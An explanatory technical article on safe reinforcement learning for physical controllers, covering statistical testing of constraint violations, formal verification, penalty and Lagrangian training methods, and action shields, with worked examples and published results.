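OmniSafe is a library of algorithms for safe reinforcement learning. Its *Case Study* plots the distribution of episode costs over the whole of training, with five runs per algorithm, and compares the worst cost and the share of costs below the limit. These plots are more informative than an average, but they leave out all points more than three standard deviations from the mean. Suppose 995 episodes have a cost of 0 and five have a cost of 100. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 7, so the filter removes all five bad episodes and the plot shows only costs of 0, even though a hard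 constraint was violated in five episodes.

A researcher can still use any of these suites to study hard limits by saving the per-step record and using it to compute the share of episodes with at least one violation. Tasks and default settings can change between software releases, so a published count should come with the release number.

### What clean episodes prove

Suppose the record really is spotless. If each episode has a probability p of containing a violation and the episodes are independent, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

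p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound on violations per episode |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Supporting the claim that fewer than 0.1% of episodes contain a violation therefore takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations, or about 4,700 episodes if one violation occurs.

In the pipeline experiment from the previous section, PPO had no breaches in 30 episodes and MPC had two. PPO's true breach rate could still be as high as 9.5%, which is more than the 6.67% observed for MPC. If the two were equally safe and had two breaches between them, MPC would have both about a quarter of the time.

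Whether a violation rate is acceptable also depends on the length of an episode. If violations occur in 0.1% of ten-second episodes, the machine would break its limit about three times in an eight-hour shift, which contains 2,880 ten-second periods.

Curcio and colleagues use this kind of reasoning during training and call it statistical model checking. The procedure draws random starting states and disturbances. If it ends without finding a failure, the probability of failure is at most ε, with confidence 1 − δ. If it finds one, it adds the failed case to the training set, and the policy needs more training and another test. Repeated testing makes it more likely that an unsafe policy passes. With δ = 0.05, a policy whose failure probability exceeds ε can pass a single test up to 5% of the time. Over ten tests of such policies, the chance that at least one passes can be as high as 40%, so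 a designer who expects many attempts has to choose a smaller δ.

Sampling can cover more states than a proof can. For the cart with a pole, Curcio and colleagues' final region had 6.14 times the volume of the region control theory could certify. With four state variables, that is about 1.57 times as far in each direction. But the guarantee is weaker, and it covers only the mix of starting states and disturbances in the test, which excludes gusts stronger than any in the simulator.

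### Why three training runs are not thirty

Thirty episodes often come from three training runs with ten episodes each. The 9.5% bound then applies only to the average violation rate of those three policies. It does not cover other policies the same training method might produce, because the thirty episodes tested only three.

Suppose a method produces a policy that never violates the constraint in 70% of training runs and one that often does in the other 30%. Three runs will all produce safe policies about 34% of the time, and the experimenter could then test each policy for a thousand episodes without seeing a violation. The sample size for judging the method is still three, however many episodes are tested. At 95% confidence, three clean training runs leave an upper bound of 63% on the share of bad ones, and five leave 45%. Gronauer used four runs per algorithm and OmniSafe used five,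 which is practical but far too few to rule out an occasional bad policy.

Kresse and colleagues trained three docking controllers in the same way, but the results differed widely. When started in the region they wanted to certify, two controllers had no unsafe runs, while the third was safe in only 75.9% of runs. Someone who had trained only the first two would have seen no sign of a problem.

An engineer about to install a particular policy needs to test that policy in more episodes, while a researcher recommending an algorithm needs more training runs.

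### Searching for failures

Random testing spends most of its runs on easy cases. The alternative is to look for failures deliberately, by choosing the starting state x₀ and the disturbances w that make the smallest margin as small as possible:

minimise minₖ h(xₖ) over x₀ and w

In falsification, a search adjusts the starting state or the gusts to reduce the margin that each simulated run returns. If the margin falls below zero, the search has found a violation that the designer can replay and study. One counterexample proves that the policy is unsafe from some states, but it doesn't show how often the policy will fail. A search that finds no violations doesn't give a 95% bound on the failure rate, because its cases are not random draws from normal operation.

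Importance sampling can estimate the frequency of rare failures. The experimenter makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, then corrects for this by weighting each violation by

(real probability of the conditions) / (probability used in the test)

Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution and the drone breaks its limit only when a gust exceeds four standard deviations, which happens about once in 31,600 runs. If the experimenter instead centres the gusts on four standard deviations, about half the runs end in a violation, and each violation gets a tiny weight to correct for the shift. A thousand such runs estimate the true probability with a standard error of about 7% of its value. Ordinary sampling would need about seven million runs for the same precision.

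However, the experimenter has to know roughly which conditions cause violations. If strong gusts from the opposite side also cause them, the shifted test will almost never produce those gusts, and the estimate will be too low with no sign that anything is wrong. Calculating the weights also requires the real distribution of gusts, which may itself be a guess. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) lists rare events over long runs among the field's open problems.

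### Proving safety for every starting state

Formal verification works with sets of states instead of single runs. A verifier takes a box of starting states, such as all positions from 0.2 to 0.3 m with all speeds from 0 to 0.5 m/s, and computes a region that contains every state the cart could reach by the next step. It repeats this for as many steps as required. If no region touches the forbidden states, no run from the original box can break the limit during those steps. Kresse and colleagues can also extend the guarantee indefinitely when all the states reachable at one step lie inside the set for the step before, because every later state must then stay inside that set too.

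The regions are usually larger than necessary, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the cart can be at 0.5 m with a speed of 1.2 m/s, or at 0.8 m with a speed of 0.8 m/s. It can stop in time from both, since p + v²/4 is 0.86 and 0.96. But the smallest box that contains both states also contains 0.8 m with 1.2 m/s, for which the sum is 1.16. The verifier then reports a possible violation from a state the cart never reaches. Splitting the box into smaller ones removes the false alarm but takes more computation.

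Marzari and colleagues point out that the most mature tools check only single decisions, such as whether a policy could ever choose "forward" when an obstacle is directly ahead. Such checks can't show that a state limit will hold, because a series of individually reasonable commands can still leave the cart unable to stop. Tools that check behavior over many steps exist, but they scale poorly and lack standard benchmarks.

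Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, show how far test results and proofs can diverge. They trained controllers with five existing safe-learning algorithms and with their own method, VSRL, which adds the verifier's results to the training objective. They then sampled ten million starting states for each controller and also tried to verify it. These are the results for a simulated quadrotor among moving obstacles:

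| Algorithm | Safe for 50 steps in sampling | Proven safe for 50 steps | Steps proven for all starting states |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 99.6% | 0% | 3 |
| PPO-PID | 99.6% | 0% | 2 |
| CAP | 99.2% | 57.1% | 8 |
| MBPPO | 99.3% | 0% | 4 |
| RESPO | 99.1% | 0% | 6 |
| VSRL | 100% | 100% | 50 |

The 0% means that the verifier could not rule out a crash from any part of the starting region, although sampling shows that these controllers rarely crash. CAP did slightly worse than PPO-Lag in sampling but far better in verification, so the proof score partly measures how easy a controller is to analyse. VSRL has an advantage on this score because it trained its controllers to be easy to analyse.

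In a lane-following task, all five older algorithms stayed safe when started from 99.9% of sampled states, but the verifier could guarantee safety for the whole starting region for only seven or eight steps. Wu and colleagues truncated their percentages instead of rounding them, so 99.9% of ten million states means between one and 10,000 failures. VSRL had no failures and was provably safe for 80 steps, but its average reward was 214, compared with 320 to 383 for the others.

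These proofs cover at most 80 steps of a 500-step episode, and safety during those steps guarantees little about the rest. With fixed obstacles, MBPPO's quadrotor was safe from 99.9% of starting states over 50 steps but from only 84.5% over 500. VSRL's perfect safety record over full episodes comes from sampling, not proof. The proofs also apply to a neural network that approximates the machine's dynamics, so they hold for the real machine only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

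Each of Wu and colleagues' older controllers failed at least once in the quadrotor test. Kresse and colleagues trained a controller to steer a simulated car past two obstacles, and it had no violations in 1,000 random runs. By the formula above, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The verifier then found a possible collision at the third step. A repair algorithm took 42 seconds to change the controller's steering in 39 small regions of the state space, and the new version passed verification. The random runs had almost never visited some of those regions. Kresse and colleagues could not tell whether the original controller had a rare fault there or the verifier had raised a false alarm.

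Kresse and colleagues also certified all three docking controllers, including one that had been safe in only 75.9% of runs before they repaired less than 0.001% of its regions. No entry in a 2025 verification competition had certified the full starting region of that task. However, Kresse and colleagues used a special type of controller that turns into a logic circuit and is easier to analyse than an ordinary neural network. Their test systems also have few state variables, and they call scaling to larger systems the most important open problem.

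## How far can penalties and cost limits in training go?

When tests show that a policy breaks its limit, the designer can change the training objective and retrain the policy. In theory, a suitable objective can make the best policy perfectly safe, but the policies trained in published experiments have often been far from perfectly safe.

### What a penalty buys

The simplest change is to subtract a fixed penalty from the reward at every step with a violation, which sets an exchange rate between reward and risk. Suppose a manoeuvre gains 1 unit of reward and leads to a violation with probability q, and a violation costs 100. On average, the manoeuvre is worth

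1 − 100q

This is positive whenever q is below 1%, so the policy with the highest expected return then takes the manoeuvre. A penalty of 1,000 lowers the threshold to 0.1%, but no finite penalty lowers it to zero. Discounting raises the threshold. If the violation comes 100 steps after the manoeuvre and γ = 0.99, the penalty of 100 counts for about 37, and the threshold becomes 2.7%.

When a violation is certain, a tiny penalty can be enough to discourage it. In the earlier sine-wave example, the perfect tracker was outside the limits at 20% of steps, while the smaller wave stayed inside and earned about 0.0025 less reward per step. A penalty of 0.02 for each step outside lowers the perfect tracker's average reward by 0.004 per step, so the smaller wave now earns more.

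A fixed penalty does not depend on the depth of the violation. Of the two cart runs in the previous section, the slow one, which went 1 cm over the mark, would receive five times the penalty of the fast one, which went 16 cm over. If the penalty is proportional to depth, the fast run receives about twice the penalty of the slow one. *Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems with Stability and Safety* (2023) uses a proportional penalty. The drawback of this approach is that very shallow violations receive almost no penalty.

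A penalty can also start before the limit. A logarithmic barrier gives the cart a penalty of −ln(1 − p) at position p, which is 0.7 at 0.5 m, 2.3 at 0.9 m and 4.6 at 0.99 m, and goes to infinity at the limit. The 2023 work on piecewise affine systems avoids such barriers partly because of those infinite values. A barrier that depends only on position gives the same penalty of 1.6 to a cart at rest at 0.8 m and to one passing 0.8 m at 1 m/s, although only the moving cart can no longer stop in time. The controller has to learn that difference from the penalties that follow.

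### Ending the episode

The designer can end the episode at the first violation instead of subtracting a penalty, so that the policy loses all later reward. If the reward at each step is between 0 and 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted total of the lost reward is at most 100.

Ending the episode when the cart crosses the limit can backfire with the usual tracking reward, which is minus the distance to the reference. If the cart is expected to stay 0.5 m from its reference, its discounted return is −50, and driving through the limit avoids most of that loss by ending the episode. The remedy is to add a constant to the reward so that continuing always gives a higher return than stopping.

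Ending the episode at every violation can also stop learning altogether. Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, trained a four-legged robot to track velocity commands under more than 60 constraint terms. A policy trained with plain termination earned no reward at all. They replaced certain termination with a probability, which for a single constraint is

δ = p_max × min(1, violation / largest recent violation)

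The algorithm multiplies all future reward by 1 − δ, but the simulated robot keeps moving, so the policy can still learn to recover. Hard constraints, such as no collisions of the knees or body, have p_max = 1. For the other constraints, including limits on joint torque, p_max rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training.

In simulation on flat ground, averaged over four training runs, the robot exceeded a torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for a competing constrained algorithm. It also earned more reward (683 against 593). The violation rate is much lower, but 0.5% still amounts to 18 seconds per hour. A torque limit should also be easier to respect than a position limit, because torque is closer to a command than to a state.

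Because the formula divides by the largest recent violation, one extreme value can make ordinary violations look negligible. *SoloParkour* (2024), which uses the same method, takes the square root of each violation to reduce this effect. A violation one hundredth the size of the largest then counts as a tenth of it.

### When a finite penalty is enough

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) provides the best theoretical argument for penalties. Its theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, a bounded reward, and runs that start in the viability kernel (the largest control-invariant set inside the limits) and end at the first violation. It also assumes that once the state leaves the kernel, a violation follows within T steps, whatever the controller does. Under these conditions, there is a finite threshold P* above which any penalty makes every optimal controller safe. Each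 of these controllers also earns as much reward as any safe controller can, so a larger penalty than necessary does not make the optimal controller more conservative.

When rewards lie between 0 and 1, their general formula shows that any penalty above the following value is enough:

[(1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + 1/γ] / γ^T

The first term in the brackets is the most reward a run can still collect once it can no longer avoid a violation, and 1/γ accounts for the reward from the step on which the run leaves the kernel. Dividing by γ^T offsets the discounting of a penalty that may be T steps away.

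If the cart's top speed is 2 m/s, it can brake to a stop within a second, so once it can no longer stop before the limit, it crosses the limit within a second. With ten control steps per second, T is about 10, and with γ = 0.99 a penalty of 13 is enough. If a violation could take 100 steps to happen, the formula would give a penalty of 177, and for 500 steps about 15,000.

This is consistent with the exchange rate of 1%. In a deterministic system, a command either keeps the state in the kernel or makes a violation certain, so no command carries only a small risk of violation. The theorem does not cover random disturbances, but Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with a set of states from which some controller can stay safe under every disturbance. Without such a set, they expect penalties to harm performance.

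The reward also affects how large the penalty must be. A simulated satellite had to keep its distance from a planet, and one reward gave it 1 point whenever the distance was about right, regardless of speed. The satellite could therefore collect points while already on course to crash or drift out of range, and the penalty had to be 111 to outweigh them. When only the exact target state earned a reward, any penalty above zero was enough. A tracking reward has the same weakness, because a cart can be exactly on its reference at 0.8 m while moving too fast to stop.

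Massiani and colleagues advise penalising the earliest state from which failure is inevitable. For the cart, this means applying the penalty as soon as p + v²/4 exceeds 1. T is then zero, and a penalty just above 2 is enough, but the designer has to know how hard the cart can brake.

Practical experience also supports the approach. The finished policy needs no model and little computation while the machine runs. Chane-Sane and colleagues ran theirs 50 times a second on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer. Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, trained walking controllers for several legged robots with constraints in the objective and had to tune only one reward coefficient. They tested the controllers in simulation and on real robots.

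### Why training misses the optimum

The theorem describes optimal controllers, but training may never find one, partly because violations become rarer as a policy improves. *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025) collects 20,000 steps of experience for each policy update. If violations are independent and occur on average once every 10,000 steps, about 14% of these batches contain none. At one violation per 100,000 steps, about 82% contain none. A batch without violations provides no direct evidence about which commands to avoid.

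A more informative cost signal may help. Zhao and colleagues, in their survey of state-wise methods, describe AutoCost, which uses an evolutionary search to find a better cost function. Policies trained with the evolved costs had no violations by the end of training, but the search is an extra step.

Large penalties also make the long-run value of a state hard to estimate. Suppose a violation carries a penalty of 10,000 and happens once in 1,000 visits to a state. The average penalty per visit is 10, with a standard deviation of about 316. Estimating that average with a standard error of 1 takes about 100,000 visits. With fewer visits, noise from the penalty hides differences of 1 or 2 units in tracking reward.

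Neural networks add another source of error because they tend to smooth out sharp changes in value. With a penalty of 10,000, the true value can drop by thousands at the edge of the viability kernel. If the network smooths out this drop, its estimates are too low just inside the edge, which makes the policy overcautious, or too high just outside it, which makes the policy unsafe. In the exact theory, a penalty above P* has no further effect on values inside the kernel, but a network's updates on one side of the edge change its estimates on the other. Massiani and colleagues say that their analysis does not hold in this case and leave open whether any finite penalty makes a neural-network controller safe.

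### Cost budgets and adjustable penalties

Constrained Markov decision processes set a limit d on the expected cost, so the designer doesn't have to choose a penalty. Wagner and colleagues give 25 as a typical limit in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and each violating step has a cost of 1, this limit allows violations at 2.5% of steps. Wagner and colleagues also found that on the easier tasks, existing algorithms were much less safe with a limit of 15 than with a limit of zero, and did not earn substantially more reward.

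Some theoretical guarantees are even looser, because an episode under the budget can offset one over it. With a budget of 25, policies that alternate between expected costs of 0 and 50 have a net excess of zero. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) also bounds the sum of the overruns alone, which it calls hard constraint violation. This measure is stricter but still uses expected cost per episode, so a policy can break a state limit without increasing the measured violation.

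The standard way to enforce a budget is to let training adjust the penalty. With J for the expected return and C for the expected cost, the algorithm changes the policy to increase

J − λ(C − d)

and updates the Lagrange multiplier λ by

λ ← max(0, λ + α(C − d))

where α is a small step size. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for violations. With a budget of 25, a cost of 45 and α = 0.01, it rises by 0.2 at each update.

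λ adjusts with a delay, so it keeps rising until the cost is back within the budget, and by then λ may be too high. The policy becomes overcautious, λ slowly falls, and the violations return. The formula for λ makes this worse. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that for a fixed policy, the best λ is either zero or the largest value allowed, depending on whether the cost is below or above the budget. The paper adds a quadratic term that makes λ change continuously with the cost.

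A small change in the penalty can switch the policy just as abruptly. Massiani and colleagues give an example in which the best policy within the risk budget takes a risky command 10% of the time. The optimal policy under a penalty always takes the command if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, a policy scores the same however often it takes the command, so the score does not favor the 10% policy. This problem arises only when the budget allows some risk.

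One remedy for the oscillation is PID control, a common method in control engineering. The standard multiplier update reacts only to the accumulated excess cost, while a PID update also responds to the current excess and its trend. In OmniSafe's experiments on four tasks, the PID update markedly reduced the worst costs compared with the standard one, but it gives the designer more settings to tune, as *CSPO* (2026) notes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further by estimating disturbances to the cost and compensating for them, but it tested this only in simulation.

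With a budget of zero, the multiplier λ can rise but never fall, because the cost is never negative and so neither is C − d. Wagner and colleagues say the starting value of λ then matters a great deal. If it is too low, the policy may remain unsafe, and if it is too high, the policy may stay overcautious permanently.

### A separate penalty for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty weight in every state, whether the cart is near the limit or far from it. State-wise methods use a neural network to give each state its own multiplier λ(x). The constraint then applies to F(x), the discounted number of future violations from that state. For a hard limit, F(x) must be zero at every starting state.

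Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why this makes oscillation worse. Raising the multiplier for a dangerous state also raises it for safe states nearby, because the network generalises. When the policy stops visiting a dangerous area, the network can forget that it was dangerous. Their algorithm, SAC-ALaM, adds a penalty on the square of F(x), which takes effect at once, while the multiplier is still catching up. It also trains the network towards an explicit target,

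max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ is the weight of the squared penalty. They prove convergence under assumptions that include a network able to represent the multipliers exactly.

Zhang and colleagues compared SAC-ALaM with seven other algorithms on eight Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of four million steps each. Its learning curves oscillated less than those of the earlier method with a multiplier network, and on average it had the best balance of reward and cost. On a navigation task, the multipliers around obstacles rose with the robot's speed, as expected if the network has learned braking distance.

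However, the experiments didn't impose a hard limit. To keep the policies from becoming too cautious, Zhang and colleagues allowed F(x) to reach 0.1. With γ = 0.99, a policy that violates its limit at 0.1% of steps meets this condition. If those violations were independent, about 63% of 1,000-step episodes would contain at least one. Zhang and colleagues also report only the average cost per episode, not the share of episodes with a violation.

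### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), introduced in 2017, builds the budget into each policy update. It looks for the policy with the highest reward among those that meet the budget and keep the probabilities of commands close to the current policy's. If no policy that close meets the budget, CPO takes a recovery step that reduces the cost as much as possible and ignores the reward.

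The recovery step can make a policy safe but useless. Suppose a robot can reach its goal only through a corridor, where it sometimes hits the wall. During recovery, the robot may learn to avoid the corridor, because that cuts the cost faster than learning to walk down the middle. It then gets little practice in the corridor. Wagner and colleagues prove that CPO can get stuck in this way in a small example with the same structure.

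Their algorithm, SB-TRPO, requires each update to achieve only a fraction, normally 75%, of the largest available cost reduction, and uses the remaining freedom to raise the reward. They compared it with ten other algorithms on seven Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five training runs of 20 million steps each and a cost limit of zero. Some of the results are below. PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag are PPO and TRPO with a Lagrange multiplier. Percentages show the share of episodes without a violation, and numbers in brackets are average rewards, counting any episode with a violation as zero.

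| Algorithm | Hopping robot with a speed limit | Car on a circular path | Car reaching goals among hazards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB-TRPO | 100% (860) | 99% (7.5) | 66% (1.4) |
| CPO | 100% (880) | 99% (0.96) | 82% (−0.73) |
| TRPO-Lag | 60% (72) | 81% (11) | 75% (0.23) |
| PPO-Lag | 58% (510) | 86% (7.5) | 45% (1.2) |

On the circular path, the closest of these tasks to tracking, SB-TRPO was as safe as CPO and earned nearly eight times the reward. Among the hazards, CPO was safer than SB-TRPO, but it earned a negative reward and still had a violation in almost one episode in five.

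Results also varied widely between training runs, which the averages don't show. On the hopping robot, PPO-Lag's 58% has a standard deviation of 44 percentage points across its five runs, close to the largest spread possible. Some runs must have produced policies that were almost always safe, while others produced policies that were almost never safe. SB-TRPO's 100% on the same robot is rounded, because its average cost was 0.00028 per episode rather than zero.

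The comparison may favour SB-TRPO, because Wagner and colleagues designed it for a limit of zero and ran the other algorithms with their library's default settings. Even so, none of the eleven algorithms came close to perfect safety on the harder tasks, which they attribute partly to sparse cost signals and noisy gradient estimates. They recommend combining SB-TRPO with safeguards that act while the machine is running.

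## How does a shield decide which actions to block?

An engineer computes a shield in advance from a finite model of the machine and a formal safety rule. The shield is a table that lists, for each state, the actions after which the machine can still stay safe. At every step while the machine runs, the shield looks up the current state and blocks any action not on the list. Its guarantee does not depend on how well training went.

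*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to reinforcement learning from earlier work on other reactive systems. The algorithm works backwards from a violation to find the states from which it is already unavoidable, such as the fast cart's state at 0.8 m in the first section.

### Removing the lost states

Suppose a cart runs on a track with positions 0 to 4 and a wall beyond 4. Its speed is 0, 1 or 2. Each action changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1 within that range, and the position then advances by the new speed. Each of the 15 states is a position and a speed, so (2, 1) means position 2 and speed 1. The safety rule is that the cart must never go beyond position 4.

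The algorithm first looks for states from which every action leads to a crash. The only one is (4, 2), where the cart moves forward by 1 and hits the wall even if it brakes. The algorithm removes this state, although it is inside the limit.

In the next round, the algorithm looks for states from which every action leads to a crash or to (4, 2). Accelerating at (2, 1) leads to (4, 2), and so does holding the speed at (2, 2). But the cart can also brake in both states, which takes it to (2, 0) or (3, 1), so neither state is lost. This round removes nothing, and the algorithm stops. These are the actions that the finished shield allows:

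| | Position 0 | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed 0 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0, +1 | 0 |
| Speed 1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0, +1 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 |
| Speed 2 | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | −1 | −1 | lost |

The 14 remaining states are the winning region, which is the control-invariant set for this model. They have 33 possible actions in total, and the shield blocks seven. A check for crashes only one step ahead would block five of these but allow acceleration at (2, 1) and constant speed at (2, 2), which both lead to (4, 2).

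Braking from speed v takes the cart another v(v − 1)/2 cells, so the winning region contains exactly the states with

p + v(v − 1)/2 ≤ 4

This is the grid version of the condition p + v²/4 ≤ 1 from the first section. If the cart's top speed were 3, the second round would also remove (2, 3), because the cart's best move from there leads to (4, 2).

### A game against everything else

Real machines are also affected by things the controller can't choose, such as wind, friction and other traffic. The algorithm usually treats these as an opponent that always makes the worst move the model permits. It removes a state if, whatever the controller does, the opponent can force a crash or a move to an already removed state. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the running time grows only linearly with the size of the graph of states and moves.

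Suppose the track is slippery, and a moving cart may slide one cell further than intended. The state (3, 2) is now lost too, since a braking cart may slide from 3 to 5. The shield also blocks every action that would bring the cart to speed 2 or keep it there, because even from position 0, moving at speed 2 could take the cart to (3, 2). It also stops a cart at rest at position 3 from moving to 4, so the cart cannot follow a reference that goes there. If the opponent could also push a cart that is standing still, it could eventually push the cart into the wall from anywhere, so no state would be safe and no shield would exist.

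The rule can cover more than a limit on the current state. Alshiekh and colleagues mention the requirement that a valve stay open for at least three seconds once it has been opened. The model then needs a timer as part of its state, which multiplies the number of states.

The shield's guarantee holds for any policy, during training and afterwards, so a shield, unlike the verifiers in the third section, doesn't require anyone to analyse the neural network. The guarantee does require that the machine starts in the winning region, that the shield receives the correct state, and that the model includes everything that can really happen. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) calls a model that meets the last requirement conformant. A conformant model can be much simpler than the machine, but if it includes slides that never happen, the shield blocks safe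 actions.

### Offering safe actions or correcting unsafe ones

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A pre-shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the policy propose any action and corrects it if it is unsafe. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes post-shields as generally easier to add, because pre-shields need a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. PPO and some other algorithms have versions that accept one.

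Krasowski and colleagues divide the interventions into replacement, projection and masking. Replacement substitutes a safe action that need not resemble the proposed one, such as full braking or a random choice among the safe actions. Projection chooses the safe action closest to the proposed one. Masking, which is what a pre-shield does, removes the unsafe actions and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

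π_safe(a) = π(a) / (total probability of all safe actions)

Suppose that at (2, 1) on the dry track, the policy accelerates with probability 60%, holds its speed with 30% and brakes with 10%. The shield blocks acceleration, and the cart then behaves as follows:

| | Brake (−1) | Hold (0) | Accelerate (+1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy without a shield | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Replacement by braking | 70% | 30% | 0% |
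| Replacement by a random safe action | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Projection | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Masking | 25% | 75% | 0% |

All four versions are equally safe, but they would track a reference differently. Replacement by braking slows the cart most often, while projection keeps the action as close as possible to the one the policy proposed. Projection requires a measure of distance between actions, which exists for accelerations but not for choices such as "open the valve" and "sound the alarm". Replacement needs only one safe action, but masking needs most or all of them, and finding them can take too long while the machine is running.

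Masking is also awkward when commands are continuous. Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of commands to a safe range, but their method requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. If a cart can accelerate between −2 and +2 m/s² and everything up to +0.5 is safe, the largest such range runs from −0.5 to +0.5. The policy then cannot brake hard, even though doing so is safe. Safety filters for continuous commands therefore usually use projection, and define what is safe with control barrier functions or short-term predictions.

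A shield that intervenes only at the last moment can also make the machine oscillate at the edge of the safe region or get stuck and never finish its task, as Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) point out in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*. Their shield checks whether the policy would propose an unsafe action within the next several steps. If so, it simulates what would happen under its own corrections and uses the results to choose a better route. In their grid-world experiments, looking only a few steps ahead was sometimes enough to find the best path. This method never allows an unsafe action, but it needs a model of the task as well as of the dangers.

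### Shields that accept some risk

The shield for the slippery track treats a slide that happens once a year in the same way as one that happens every minute. A probabilistic shield takes the frequency into account. It first computes the risk of each action, which is the probability of a violation if the controller takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible:

risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × (lowest possible risk from s′)

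The sum runs over all possible next states s′. The shield blocks the action if its risk exceeds a threshold that the designer chooses.

Suppose a moving cart slides with probability 5% at each step. From (3, 2), the lowest possible risk is 5%, because a slide during braking causes a crash. Accelerating at (0, 1) leads to (2, 2) with probability 95%, where the cart can still brake without risk, and to (3, 2) with probability 5%, so the risk is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%. Accelerating at (1, 1) leads to (3, 2) or, after a slide, to (4, 2), where a crash is certain, so the risk is 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05, or 9.75%. With a threshold of 1%, the shield allows the cart to accelerate at (0, 1) but not at (1, 1). The cart can now use speed 2 at the start of the track, which the worst-case shield never allowed.

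*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* tests shields on a simulated delivery drone that the wind blows off course with probability 5%. The shields looked 20 steps ahead and had thresholds of 0%, 3% and 5%. With a threshold of 0%, the drone learned to fly all the way around a building. With a threshold of 3% or 5%, it learned to fly between the buildings, slightly farther from the walls than without a shield. It also learned faster and earned more reward at these two thresholds than with no shield or a threshold of 0%. Stricter thresholds led to fewer violations during training.

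However, the threshold limits the risk of each action, not of the whole run. Suppose a manoeuvre has a 5% risk and otherwise leaves the machine where it started. A shield with a threshold of 5% allows it every time, and after 20 attempts the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* accepts this drawback because the alternative, which takes past risks into account, tends to be overcautious and hard to compute.

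*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can always keep the probability of violation within a set limit without sometimes interfering with a policy that already meets it. In the paper's example, the limit is 50%, and the machine enters one of two states with equal probability. Each state has a safe action and a bad action that always ends in a violation. If the shield allows the bad action in both states, it permits a policy that takes it in both and so always ends in a violation. If the shield blocks the bad action in either state, it interferes with a policy that takes it only in that state and so meets the limit.

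Any such shield must therefore assume something about what the policy would have done in the other state. Heck and colleagues tested a pessimistic shield that assumes the worst. It guarantees that the limit is met, but in practice it allowed only the actions that a zero-risk shield would allow. Their optimistic shield assumes the best and blocked only a few clearly dangerous actions, but it doesn't guarantee the limit. They also built shields from a growing record of the choices made so far. These guarantee the limit and allow more actions, although the record may have to be very large. For a hard state constraint, the permitted probability is zero, so a shield can be completely safe and still allow every safe policy.

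### Shielding a hypersonic aircraft

Rastgoftar (2026), in *Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning with Viability-Based Action Shielding for Hypersonic Longitudinal Flight*, applied masking to a simple tracking task. The controller has to hold a simulated aircraft in level flight at 35 km and 2,500 m/s, or about Mach 8. The state consists of altitude, speed, flight-path angle and mass, and the controller sets the angle of attack and the throttle. Dynamic pressure, aerodynamic load, heating and Mach number have hard limits, and the Mach number must stay between 4 and 15. The "safety box" of ±8 km, ±800 m/s and ±5 degrees around the target is a soft limit, so leaving it only reduces the reward.

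Rastgoftar divided the state space into about 10,000 cells and allowed 20 commands, each combining one of five angles of attack with one of four throttle settings. For each cell, he computed the effect of every command from one representative state. He then removed any cell without a command that both respected the hard limits and led to a remaining cell, and repeated this until there were no more cells to remove. He trained the policy with Q-learning and let it choose only commands that met both conditions.

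The published test is a single run that starts with the flight-path angle outside the box. The aircraft returns to the box, settles towards its target and breaks no hard limit. Rastgoftar reports no comparison with an unmasked controller and no violation count over many runs. Even if the starting state had been random, one run without a violation would show only that the violation rate is at most 95%, with 95% confidence, by the formula in the third section. The target is also far from both Mach limits, so the run hardly tests them. Rastgoftar credits the mask with keeping the aircraft inside the box, but the mask enforces only the hard limits, so any tendency to stay in the box has to come from the reward.

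Using a single representative state per cell is a more serious weakness. In the cart example from the first section, the limit is at 1 m and the brakes slow the cart at 2 m/s². A cell might cover positions from 0.9 to 1.0 m and speeds from 0.8 to 1.0 m/s. A cart anywhere in this cell will pass the limit even if it brakes, because even the slowest cart at 0.9 m needs another 0.16 m to stop. But if the time step is 10 milliseconds, a cart in the middle of the cell that brakes for one step moves only 9 mm and slows by 0.02 m/s, so it is still in the same cell. Since braking leads to a cell that hasn't been removed, the algorithm never removes this one. Whether this happens with the hypersonic aircraft depends on the time step and the size of the cells. The method guarantees safety for the finite model, but the guarantee doesn't automatically extend to the real aircraft, whose state is continuous.

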